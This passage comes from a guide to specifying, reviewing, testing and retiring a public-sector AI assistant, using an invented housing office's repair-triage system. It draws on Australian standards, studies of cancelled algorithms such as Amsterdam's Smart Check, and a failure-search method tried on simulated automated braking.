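Someone has to be able to switch the assistant off at any hour. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to make sure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. In the invented office, this includes the duty officer as well as the owner, because the owner will probably be asleep if a problem occurs at two in the morning. The owner decides whether to switch the assistant on again.

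The office limits handovers to 2,000 a year, but in a freezing week there might be about 27 a day, five times the average. If the officer spends ten minutes on each case, including ringing the tenant, the handovers take four and a half hours of a shift that also has more real emergencies than usual. A requirement based on the yearly average would leave the office short of staff when D2 matters most, so the draft bases staffing on the number of cases waiting.

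The notice period for supplier changes must also leave time for testing. The shortest acceptance test uses about ten weeks of new emergencies, so thirty days' notice would force the office to reuse old test cases or accept the new model on trust. Under the Australian standard, agencies are to understand what automatic model updates would mean and whether they can disable them. A small city may have no influence over a large model company, but it can put the notice period in its contract with the assistant's supplier, which can choose a model whose version stays fixed for long enough. The city and the supplier might also agree in advance that some changes don't need a new test (see the section on checking in operation).

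Complaints can reveal emergencies that the assistant missed, but they are useful only if the person who answers them can correct the decision and, preferably, explain it. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One recipient asked the state to switch the algorithm off. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state could explain the cut.

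People may have problems with a system and not complain. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests offering several ways to object, including anonymous ones where needed, and checking whether some groups have stopped using the system. If tenants who write English as a second language sent 10% of the invented office's requests before the release and 6% afterwards, some of them may have given up on the form, and the miss rate would not include their emergencies.

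Australian agencies must monitor costs, because AI systems can be much more expensive to run than ordinary software. The invented office should count its own staff's time as a cost. At ten minutes each, the cases handed over to staff alone take 333 hours a year, a sixth of the time needed to read every request. The office should also set its cost limit carefully, because if the supplier charges by the message and the software stops when the budget runs out, it will stop in a month with many messages, perhaps during a storm.

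### Switching it off

The Digital Transformation Agency has seven criteria for decommissioning, as the retire stage is also called. Agencies must meet all of them:

| Criterion | What the agency must do | What this could mean in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | Define which parts it will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why | The assistant goes, while the web form and booking software stay |
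| 143 | Analyse the effects on its operations, stakeholders and legal obligations | Staff will have to read 110 requests a day |
| 144 | Tell the people affected when and why the system will end, and what alternatives they have | Tenants learn that staff now read their requests, and which number to ring in an emergency |
| 145 | Keep compliance records, including those produced during retirement | Decision records and test results stay with the office |
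| 146 | Disable computing resources that only this system uses | The assistant loses access to the contractor's calendar |
| 147 | Securely decommission or repurpose all the system's computing resources, including shared ones | The supplier wipes its copies of tenants' messages |
| 148 | Complete the decommissioning record and update other documents | The duty officer's handbook no longer mentions the assistant |

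Criteria 145 and 147 can conflict if an agency carries them out in the wrong order. Under the guidance on criterion 147, agencies should wipe storage devices and make sure no data remains in cloud services, which may hold the only copy of the records they should keep under criterion 145. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on AI agents makes this mistake more likely because it lists each agent's logs among the things to remove or repurpose. An office could easily delete the only evidence of why an agent moved a booking. The invented office's draft therefore has the supplier delete its copies only after the office has checked its own.

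ISO/IEC separates data decommissioning, which covers secure deletion, archiving and reuse, from system decommissioning, which covers what happens to the system regardless of the data. In the invented office, a tenant might bring a legal claim over a flooded flat a year after the assistant has been retired, and the office would need the original message. While the assistant is still running, the office may also have to delete the messages of a tenant who has moved away.

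If the office rents the model, it has no copy to preserve. It can keep the instructions, the fixed code, the test cases and every recorded decision, which together show what the assistant did but not what it would have done if a tenant had worded a message differently. If the office expects to need to test this in an investigation, it has to pay the supplier to keep the model available for some time after retirement.

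The seven criteria don't specify when an agency should retire a system, or require the agency to review decisions the system got wrong. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawing AI systems that covers both. The first step is to define what triggers a withdrawal, such as an operational failure, a finding of bias, a regulator's order, the end of a supplier's contract or the loss of the ability to maintain the system. The next is to "freeze" the decision footprint by saving outputs, decision logs and snapshots of the data before anyone changes them. Later steps give people a way to challenge past decisions and name an officer responsible for any remaining harm. Frimpong has not tested the protocol on a real withdrawal.

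### How real systems have ended

Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled (*Automating Public Services*, 2022). They asked experts and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, and found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. Of the other 43, three ended during development, nine after a trial and 31 after the system had gone into use.

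Ending a system at that late stage usually involved outside pressure. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 cases, and a government review or legal challenge to 18. Across all 61 cases, the most common reason was the public body's own doubt that the system worked, which contributed to 31 of the decisions. Many of these bodies could presumably have stopped earlier if they had decided beforehand what result would count as not working. The triggers in the invented office's draft are meant to prompt a decision about stopping before media coverage forces one.

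A company's decision to withdraw its product contributed to only three of the 61 cancellations. This count is weak evidence about the risk for an office that rents a language model today, because the search took place before public bodies could build assistants based on such models. The search would also probably have missed systems that ended quietly when a product was discontinued. Redden and colleagues could not work out what share of all automated systems were cancelled, because governments rarely kept public registers of them. But their cases show that a system can stay in use for a long time, as when Los Angeles police used the crime prediction program PredPol from 2009 to 2020. After 11 years, an office may have few people left who remember how to do the job without the software.

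Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of them, the owner abandoned the algorithm. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms on which other procedures depended. When courts ruled against algorithms that decided how much care people received, officials had to quickly set up a new process, for example by training human assessors. The researchers advise owners to limit such dependencies, and to plan and budget for a time when the algorithm is no longer available.

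Retiring a system was also slow when its owner resisted. Every case that a court or government body settled by enforcing existing law took much longer than the others, often several years. Arkansas stopped using its algorithm about three years after people's care hours fell.

Most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider its earlier decisions. Employers did not look again at rejected CVs, as far as the researchers could tell, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. In Arkansas, three people affected by cuts received a total of $460,000 in a settlement, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing. The state paid the whole settlement, with no contribution from the organisation that had developed the algorithm. A buyer that wants its supplier to share the cost of correcting mistakes has to say so in the contract.

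The researchers drew the 40 cases from public sources and chose them because someone had campaigned against the algorithm. The sample is therefore less likely to include an owner who quietly wrote to everyone affected, and the finding that most owners left past decisions alone may not hold for retirements in general. It does show that owners can't be assumed to correct past decisions, even after a public dispute.

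Correcting every decision may still not undo all the harm. In 2020, an algorithm helped to set grades for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. After protests, the exam boards withdrew the results and used teachers' assessments instead. In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan and colleagues (2022) use this case to argue that removing an algorithm does not necessarily undo its consequences. The arrangements that made the algorithm possible can outlast it, and Ehsan and colleagues warn that harm may be harder to notice when there is no longer an algorithm to blame.

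In the invented office, the urgencies that the assistant assigned would stay in the repair records after it was withdrawn. If it had missed 2% of emergencies and raised false alarms on 1% of other repairs for three years, the records could list 48 emergencies as routine and up to 1,176 routine repairs as emergencies. If a new supplier trained its product on these records, the product would learn some of the old assistant's mistakes. Frimpong suggests asking whether current records still contain classifications from the withdrawn system. The office can answer that only if each record shows whether the assistant or a person set the urgency, and whether a contractor later confirmed it.

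There is little evidence about how common such after-effects are. Frimpong discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped because it marked women down, but no public account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards. More is known about the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid each falsely accused family €30,000, whereas Frimpong reports that in 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Both may be right if the remaining families were paid later, but then many waited two years or more after the authority stopped using the algorithm.

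### The case against planning retirement early

Planning a system's retirement before it exists can look like a waste of time. Twelve of the 43 systems that got beyond a ban in Redden and colleagues' study never went into regular use, so retirement plans for them would have gone unused. By the time the invented office retires its assistant, the supplier, the model and the law may all have changed. Extra clauses also give a supplier a reason to raise its price, and tenants are left with the old service while lawyers discuss the wording.

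The objection is valid for the detailed shutdown plan. Nobody can usefully list the servers to wipe before they have been chosen, and the Australian standard places the decommissioning plan in the final stage. For pilots and early experiments, the standard's criteria are only guidance.

But most of the retirement requirements in the draft are useful well before retirement. Decision records help the office answer complaints, and its own copy of the data lets it test a competitor's product. Staff who can take over within four hours are also useful during a power cut at the supplier. If two people each spend a day on the rehearsal every three months, it takes about 60 hours a year, or 3% of the time needed to read all the requests. If the office instead needed three weeks to find and train people, about 46 emergencies would arrive in the meantime.

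The head of repairs and the supplier also have a reason to agree before release who will repair past mistakes. Frimpong admits that an organisation with a failed system has little incentive to document the failure or name the person responsible, because others could use the documents against it. Frimpong therefore expects such protocols to spread mainly through regulation and purchasing contracts, with some legal protection for people who report failures honestly. Before release there is no failure to hide, so the two parties are more likely to accept a duty that may later embarrass either of them.

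No study here compares organisations that planned for retirement with similar ones that did not. The scramble to replace the care algorithms suggests that a back-up plan would have helped, but officials might have ignored the plan or found it out of date. The invented office's reason to plan early is mostly cost, and the case is strongest for things it could not obtain later, such as version records and the right to have data deleted. A four-week pilot in which staff already read every message needs much less planning. The office could manage with a clause that makes the supplier delete the messages afterwards and a named person who rings any tenant whose emergency the assistant missed.

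## Reviewing the draft requirements with many stakeholders

The draft for the invented housing office now covers everything from the first booking to the deletion of the last message. But the few people who wrote it probably all work for the office or the supplier, and they don't know whether all its domain assumptions are true. The office should have other people review the draft while it is still easy to change.

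### Timing, guests and papers

The review should therefore come before the office signs a contract or settles on a design. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a toolkit for US defence projects, places stakeholder engagement even earlier, in a first stage that ends with a decision on whether to continue, and teams define requirements only after that. The invented office could do both by talking to a few tenants and contractors before writing anything, while hiring another member of staff is still a real alternative, and then holding the full review once it has a draft.

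The review should include people who can check the domain assumptions, as well as people who will not use the system. In the incidents that *AI Harmonics* (2025) classified, users and vulnerable groups suffered the most harm and investors almost none. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the system. The two studies disagree about users, perhaps because the second covers only generative AI, but both give the office a reason to invite people who had no part in ordering the assistant. In the invented case, a tenant whose upstairs neighbour reports a leak may never have written to the office, but her ceiling could collapse if the assistant files the leak as routine.

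CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also recommends involving people with useful knowledge, such as a gas engineer, even if they will never use the system or need anything from it. The office should invite at least one person who dislikes the whole idea, because that person has probably already thought about how it could go wrong.

A week before the review, each guest should get two or three pages in a language they read well, covering the objective, the requirements in ordinary words, and the assumptions. Ten old repair requests, each with what the assistant should do with it, will help more than a diagram. The papers should also list the alternatives the office rejected, with their costs, and say which decisions are still open. If the contract is already signed, the guests should know that before they agree to attend.

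### From a worry to a changed requirement

At the session, everyone writes alone for ten minutes before anyone speaks. Otherwise the head of repairs is likely to speak first, the others will comment on what he raises, and a tenant with a different worry may keep it to herself.

Vague worries are hard to act on. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model suggests risks in a brainstorming session, and the model's instructions would suit people equally well. The model must name one specific risk in under ten words and include how the harm comes about. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one.

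The group then works through four situations. In the first, the assistant meets every requirement and somebody is still worse off. In the second, somebody uses it for an unintended purpose, such as a landlord's agent writing in a tenant's name. The third concerns people who never reach the assistant, and the fourth concerns a duty officer's shift during a freezing week. Someone outside the project should chair, so that the people who want the assistant don't also decide which concerns are worth discussing.

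To act on a concern, the office has to find which line of the satisfaction argument the concern affects. If an assumption is false, the office changes a requirement, the specification or the surroundings. If every line holds and somebody still suffers, the requirement or the objective is wrong. If people disagree about whether something will happen, the office writes a test and fixes the pass mark in advance. If no wording or test would make a feature acceptable, the office doesn't build it. The whole system may also turn out to be unacceptable, and the chair should say at the start that this is possible.

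Each concern goes into a record in the words of the person who raised it, with the decision, the reason and the name of whoever decided. People who still disagree write their own dissent, which nobody edits. Within three weeks they get a written reply that explains what evidence would change the office's decision. The record then goes to the people who approve the funding. Tradewind's toolkit has a similar step, in which teams write "ethical statements of concern" and assess them alongside the requirements before they develop or buy anything.

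### One session at the invented office

Suppose ten people meet for three hours: three tenants who speak little English, their interpreter, a duty officer, two dispatchers who send out the contractor's crews, a gas engineer, the supplier's engineer and the head of repairs.

The draft limits the assistant to written requests in English, and staff read the one in ten that come in another language. One tenant explains that she never writes to the office in Spanish because she assumes nobody there would understand it. When the power failed in her flat in January, she wrote "there is no light", because the Spanish word *luz* means both light and electricity. The assistant would probably file this as a broken bulb. Her message is in English, so it meets the operating conditions, but D1 is false for her because a competent reader wouldn't recognise the emergency either. The office changes the operating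 conditions so that the form invites tenants, in several languages, to write in the language they know best. If this doubles the number of requests in other languages to 8,000, staff will need 400 hours a year to read them instead of 200.

The dispatchers object to the integration requirement that every booking reach the contractor's calendar within one minute. Nobody looks at the calendar between ten at night and six in the morning, when the crews work by telephone, so a booking made at five past ten would go unseen for almost eight hours. When the office listed obstacles, it considered asking the contractor to confirm each booking, but it left this out of the draft. The draft now requires a crew member to confirm every urgent booking within 15 minutes. Otherwise, fixed code rings the second crew and then the duty officer.

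The gas engineer asks what the tenant does while waiting for a visit. The assistant can meet every requirement by booking one for the next afternoon, but its confirmation may persuade somebody to stay in a flat that is filling with gas. So the office adds to the behaviour requirement. The web form must show a gas warning and the emergency number before the tenant can type, and every emailed request must get the same warning within a minute. Fixed code can handle both without having to recognise a gas leak.

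She also describes messages that suggest carbon monoxide without containing the word "gas", such as "the boiler flame has gone yellow" or "we all get headaches at home". The office asks gas engineers to write 30 messages like these for the acceptance test. Even 30 correct answers would show only that the miss rate for such messages is below 9.5%, so the office decides to investigate every miss rather than set an acceptable miss rate.

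Finally, the supplier offers a feature that lowers the urgency of requests from tenants who have raised false alarms before. The tenants point out that somebody with an intermittent fault would look like a liar. The office drops the feature, although the dispatchers disagree. The record might look like this:

| Concern | Raised by | Decision | Disagreement on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power cut can read like a broken bulb | Tenants | Change the operating conditions | Head of repairs: reading may take 200 more hours a year |
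| Crews don't see night bookings | Dispatchers | Change the integration requirement | None |
| A tenant waits at home with a gas leak | Gas engineer | Change the behaviour requirement | Supplier: tenants may learn to ignore a warning they always see |
| Messages about carbon monoxide don't mention gas | Gas engineer | Add a test of 30 messages | Supplier: 30 messages can't establish a rate |
| Past false alarms count against a tenant | Tenants | Don't build the feature | Dispatchers: false alarms will go on using up the crews' time |

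The session takes 40 hours of people's time, including an hour of reading per person. If preparation and replies take another 40 hours, the total is 4% of the time needed to read a year's requests. The confirmation rule alone could justify those 80 hours.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Invented reviewers are helpful, and their concerns fit into a table. In Amsterdam, the reviewers wanted the city to abandon the project.

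The project was Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes examining it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city disclosed the models and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own data and sent them the totals.

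When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first decision. The objective was to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

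It chose a model that lets people see how each factor affects the score. The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The city also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

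| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the third measure and all other applicants worse on the others. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, but it was about values, and the people who would bear the burden had a claim to take part in it.

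### The clients' council and the correction

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop it. The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from groups that represented them. It first saw the plan in the autumn of 2021, about two years after the design work began.

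The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam lists the reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat age and some other characteristics as signs of risk. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

According to the council's letter, about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a model catches all 30 frauds in 1,000 applications and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 970. It flags 127 people, and 97 of them (76%) have committed no fraud. The city could have answered that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common. But the objection was to the objective itself, so the city could not resolve it by choosing different variables.

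The city responded by using fewer variables and removing age, which was an improvement. It then continued without the council, which had already stopped taking part.

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on about a year's applications. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals.

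To correct the model, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

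Lighthouse found that the correction made other disparities worse. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew on the third measure in the table, and full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse relative to them. The city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. A council of benefit recipients might well have suggested including this, so an office should ask its reviewers which groups to test as well as what they think of the system.

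### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

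The city gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It provides no figures for this, whereas the journalists based their account on totals that the city had supplied, so theirs is better supported. But the pilot may not have allowed a clear comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with.

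In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. The pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city council agreed with the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Reviewers had caught the use of age and the excessive number of variables. The Participation Council and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also warned that the system might discriminate. De Zwart pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still be unfair to migrant women. But neither predicted that the corrected model would be harder on women and Dutch applicants, which became clear only when it was used on real applications. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic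 discrimination*, published by Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, Hilde Weerts argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

One of the pilot's failures, flagging too many people, was easier to foresee. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but not the new bias. A reviewer with no knowledge of the mathematics could have found the flagging problem by asking how the training cases differed from future applicants.

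Stopping the pilot also sent applicants back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, who sat on the Participation Council, said its members had always considered the old process discriminatory. Anyone who reviews a proposed system should therefore see results for the process it would replace, and the city deserves credit for measuring them.

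### Advice without power

The Participation Council could advise the city but couldn't stop it. Even the elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter and the same month the pilot was due to begin. Critics of consultation would recognise the pattern, in which officials invite comments, adopt the suggestions that fit the plan, and then cite the consultation as evidence that the plan is legitimate.

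Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly, according to the municipality's official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice doesn't mention Smart Check. The replacement council has up to twelve seats, and clients or their organisations hold at least six of them (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025). A separate set of rules bars former members of the Participation Council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This can bring in new people, but it also means that nobody on the new council will have attended the Smart Check meetings as a member of the old one.

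*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving affected communities a veto and a role at every stage, from framing the problem to maintaining the system. The proposal is based partly on four workshops in Montréal, where the 20 participants argued that the people who live with a system's results should hold the power to decide. Nine were researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates, so the workshops are better evidence of what professionals think about sharing power than of what residents would do with it.

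In Amsterdam, a veto would have ended Smart Check before it reached a real applicant, and as far as anyone can tell, that would have been the right decision. But three tenants at a meeting in the invented city don't represent all the others, some of whom would get faster repairs from a good assistant. A narrower power seems better there, one that stops the office from signing the contract until the elected council has read the dissents and the office's replies. This leaves the decision with people whom tenants can vote out, and it makes objections more awkward to ignore.

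### Whether outsiders and tools find different harms

Reviewing draft requirements with many stakeholders is useful because developers don't foresee every risk themselves. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that developers had foreseen with harms recorded in the news. Problems with a system's capabilities and safety made up 37% of the developers' risks but 24% of the recorded harms. Discrimination and toxic content made up over 44% of the developers' risks but 27% of the recorded harms. All other subjects together therefore made up about half of the recorded harms but only about a fifth of the risks that developers had foreseen.

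The developers could still be right about the risks they named. News reports are also more likely to cover dramatic harms than minor ones, such as a tenant waiting an extra day, and the two sources may cover different systems. The comparison shows which risks a team working alone is likely to consider first.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) comes closer to testing a method. It compared a control group with people who worked with stories and people who also discussed them. Three of 17 categories (worse health, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy) accounted for 79% of the harms the control group named. The story groups spread their answers more widely across the categories, and the group with discussion did so the most. Only that group named cultural harms, political and civic harms, and violence that technology makes easier.

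The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 if every answer falls into one category, 2 if the answers divide equally among four, and about 4.1 if they divide equally among all 17. Both story groups scored significantly higher than the control group, and discussion significantly increased the score again (p < .001 in each case). This supports holding a conversation instead of posting a questionnaire. But H rises whenever answers are more varied, even if the additional harms are far-fetched.

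A common criticism of the exercise is that a group that has to imagine disasters will imagine some that never happen, and the office will pay to prevent them. The invented office can limit the cost by asking for the chain of events behind each concern and then looking for the cheapest check. If somebody fears that a neighbour could cancel a tenant's repair, a tester can try it in five minutes. A concern that nobody can connect to any line of the draft can stay in the record without changing a requirement.

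Software can also suggest harms, and *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that do this. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures could affect different stakeholders. BLIP collects and sorts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles. While a developer is writing a prompt, Farsight finds reports of past incidents that resemble it and lets the developer explore and edit a generated list of uses, stakeholders and harms.

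*Farsight* (2024) reports an experiment with 42 people who were building prototypes with AI. It compared the usefulness of the full tool and a reduced version with that of existing resources. All the participants came from one large US technology company, so the experiment concerns what a tool adds to developers' own thinking and can't show whether the tool would replace a gas engineer.

It might not, because a language model can raise the general worry that tenants may describe faults badly in a second language, but is much less likely to mention that this contractor's crews ignore their calendar after ten at night, which nobody has written down. *ECHO* (2025) makes the related point that ordinary people's perspectives may reveal everyday consequences that expert assessments overlook. The invented office could use a tool before the session to find kinds of people it forgot to invite.

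### Filling in an impact assessment

Many organisations are required, or choose, to record possible harms on a form as part of an *impact assessment*, a structured process for considering how a proposed system could affect people and their surroundings. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), the forms range from open questionnaires to scorecards. Some governments already require them. In that study, classroom teams each completed one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, designed either for general use or for interviewing job candidates. The study concluded that such forms have the potential to help people imagine harms and reduce them. This is encouraging, but the study did not test the forms on a real system, with people depending on it and a supplier waiting for the answer.

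Amsterdam completed several assessments of Smart Check, including one on data protection, one on human rights and algorithms, and one on artificial intelligence, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Before the pilot had produced any results, the entry also stated that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims were based on earlier tests, and according to the journalists' figures, the pilot did not confirm them. An assessment form can make a team ask whether a system is fair, but the team can only answer from the evidence available at the time.

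Some developers don't think the form concerns them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) proposes using memorable stories to engage them. In the invented office, a supplier's engineer who has heard a tenant describe three days without power may need less persuasion that the form concerns them.

The invented office should hold its review first, then fill in the form from the record. People who start with the form will tend to look for harms that fit its boxes. The form still works as a checklist after the review, since an empty box may point to something everybody at the session missed.

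### People who were not in the room

Even a carefully chosen group of reviewers leaves people out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, of whom 68% were men. Of the 211 whose region it recorded, 167 worked in North America or Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Despite its expertise in AI, a panel like this can know very little about how a family in Lagos would use it.

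The gap in the invented office would be similar but smaller. Tenants who come to a three-hour meeting on a weekday have the time and trust the office enough to attend. Paying tenants and covering their costs both help. A participant in Mushkani and colleagues' workshops said monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. But money won't bring in a tenant who is afraid of officials, or one who works nights and needs to sleep during the day.

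The office can go to some of these people instead, by sending an interpreter to a food bank or asking a district nurse what she sees in the flats she visits. It can also search its repair records for emergencies that contractors found while mending something else, and ring those tenants to ask why they never reported the emergency.

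## Testing before release and revising requirements after failures

After the review, the supplier can build a first version of the invented housing office's assistant, and the office can test it. The acceptance test checks the requirements in the draft, but testing also reveals situations the draft doesn't cover. Suppose a tester plays a tenant who reports water coming through the ceiling, then writes an hour later, "It's stopped now, don't worry." The assistant cancels the emergency visit. The tester can't mark this as right or wrong, because the draft protects other tenants' bookings but has no rule for a tenant who withdraws a report. A contractor explains that water may still be lying above the ceiling, next to the wiring, so the office adds a requirement that only the duty officer may cancel an emergency visit, and only after ringing the tenant.

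This gap was easy to close because nobody had an interest in leaving it open. Deciding what to change is harder when the assistant fails a requirement that the office did write down, the launch date is near, and the requirement is the easiest thing to change.

### From a failed test to a change

Bennaceur and colleagues propose REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail), a procedure for such decisions. It starts from the satisfaction argument, D, S ⊨ R, and searches for situations in which the argument does not hold.

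Engineers first write a grammar, a set of rules for combining an actor, an environment and a behaviour into a scenario. For example, a child might cross the road from left to right in fog. Let θ be one such combination and D(θ) a description of the surroundings in that scenario. A program runs many scenarios in a simulator and creates new ones, mainly from those in which the system violates a requirement, to find rare combinations that a tester might not think of.

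The engineers then discard failures outside the operating conditions. A failure counts only if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

The symbol ⊭ means that the requirement fails in this scenario, and Φ is a check, written in advance, that the scenario is physically possible and within the agreed conditions. For example, if a braking system fails only in extreme fog, the engineers may have learned that they never stated how much fog it must handle.

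They group the remaining failures by what the scenarios have in common and treat each group as an obstacle. The formal definition of an obstacle is a little too strict for learned systems, because a condition such as small size often makes a failure likely but not certain.

Finally, the engineers choose what to change. They can change the system's training data, its model or the code around the model. They can also make the requirement more exact, or state an assumption they had taken for granted. Then they search for failures again, because a repair can cause new ones.

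The invented office has no simulator for tenants, but it can follow the same steps with messages. Its grammar might combine a kind of fault, a way of describing it and a time of day. Suppose the assistant misfiles "funny smell near the cooker", "buzzing behind the wall" and an emergency in Spanish. Staff are supposed to read requests in Spanish, so the third error isn't evidence of how well the model judges English messages, but the office still has to find out why the request didn't reach staff. The other two are hard to classify because tenants describe what they notice, not what is broken. The supplier could give the model examples of such messages, or the web form could ask about smells and noises. Changing the requirement would make no sense here, because a gas leak is an emergency however the tenant describes it.

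### The automated-braking experiment

Bennaceur and colleagues tried REAL on a simulated car. YOLOv5s, a model trained on a standard collection of photographs called COCO, checked camera images for pedestrians, and ordinary code applied the brakes when the model detected one.

In 25 runs with varied pedestrians, clothes and places, the car detected people unreliably. The researchers then varied one or two features at a time. With weather and clothing fixed, the model consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, but was fairly stable with adults. They tested each combination of two distances and two crossing directions in 15 runs with adults and 15 with children. The car could also fail with an adult at short distance, perhaps because of a cluttered background. It braked late for at least one adult in bright clothes. In 50% fog, with five runs each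 for adults and children, the model missed every child and sometimes detected adults late. The researchers counted these as valid failures because people drive in such fog.

They grouped the failures under three obstacles (small size, poor contrast and poor visibility) and tried five kinds of repair:

| Change | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Larger version of the model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55. Time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and late braking at short distance persisted |
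| More training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | In scenarios that had failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather. In 50% fog, successful braking rose from 0% to 100% |
| Brief retraining on 50 recorded failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
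| More exact requirements and operating conditions | Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence, and graded guarantees when the model is unsure |

The table supports finding the obstacle before choosing the repair. A buyer who looked only at average precision would have chosen the larger model, which didn't solve the problem. Fifty examples of the right kind of failure didn't solve it either, but a thousand pictures of children did.

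Two collisions in 25 runs show only that the true collision rate is below about 23%, at 95% confidence. If the fog test after retraining again used five runs, five successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The additional training pictures came from the same simulator as the test, so part of the improvement may come from the model adapting to simulated images. The researchers attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower processing, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so there is probably another cause.

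The result for gentle braking also lacks a figure for unnecessary braking, one of the two main failures of the original system. This matters because a car can avoid hitting children by braking at every shadow, just as an assistant can catch every emergency by marking every request as one.

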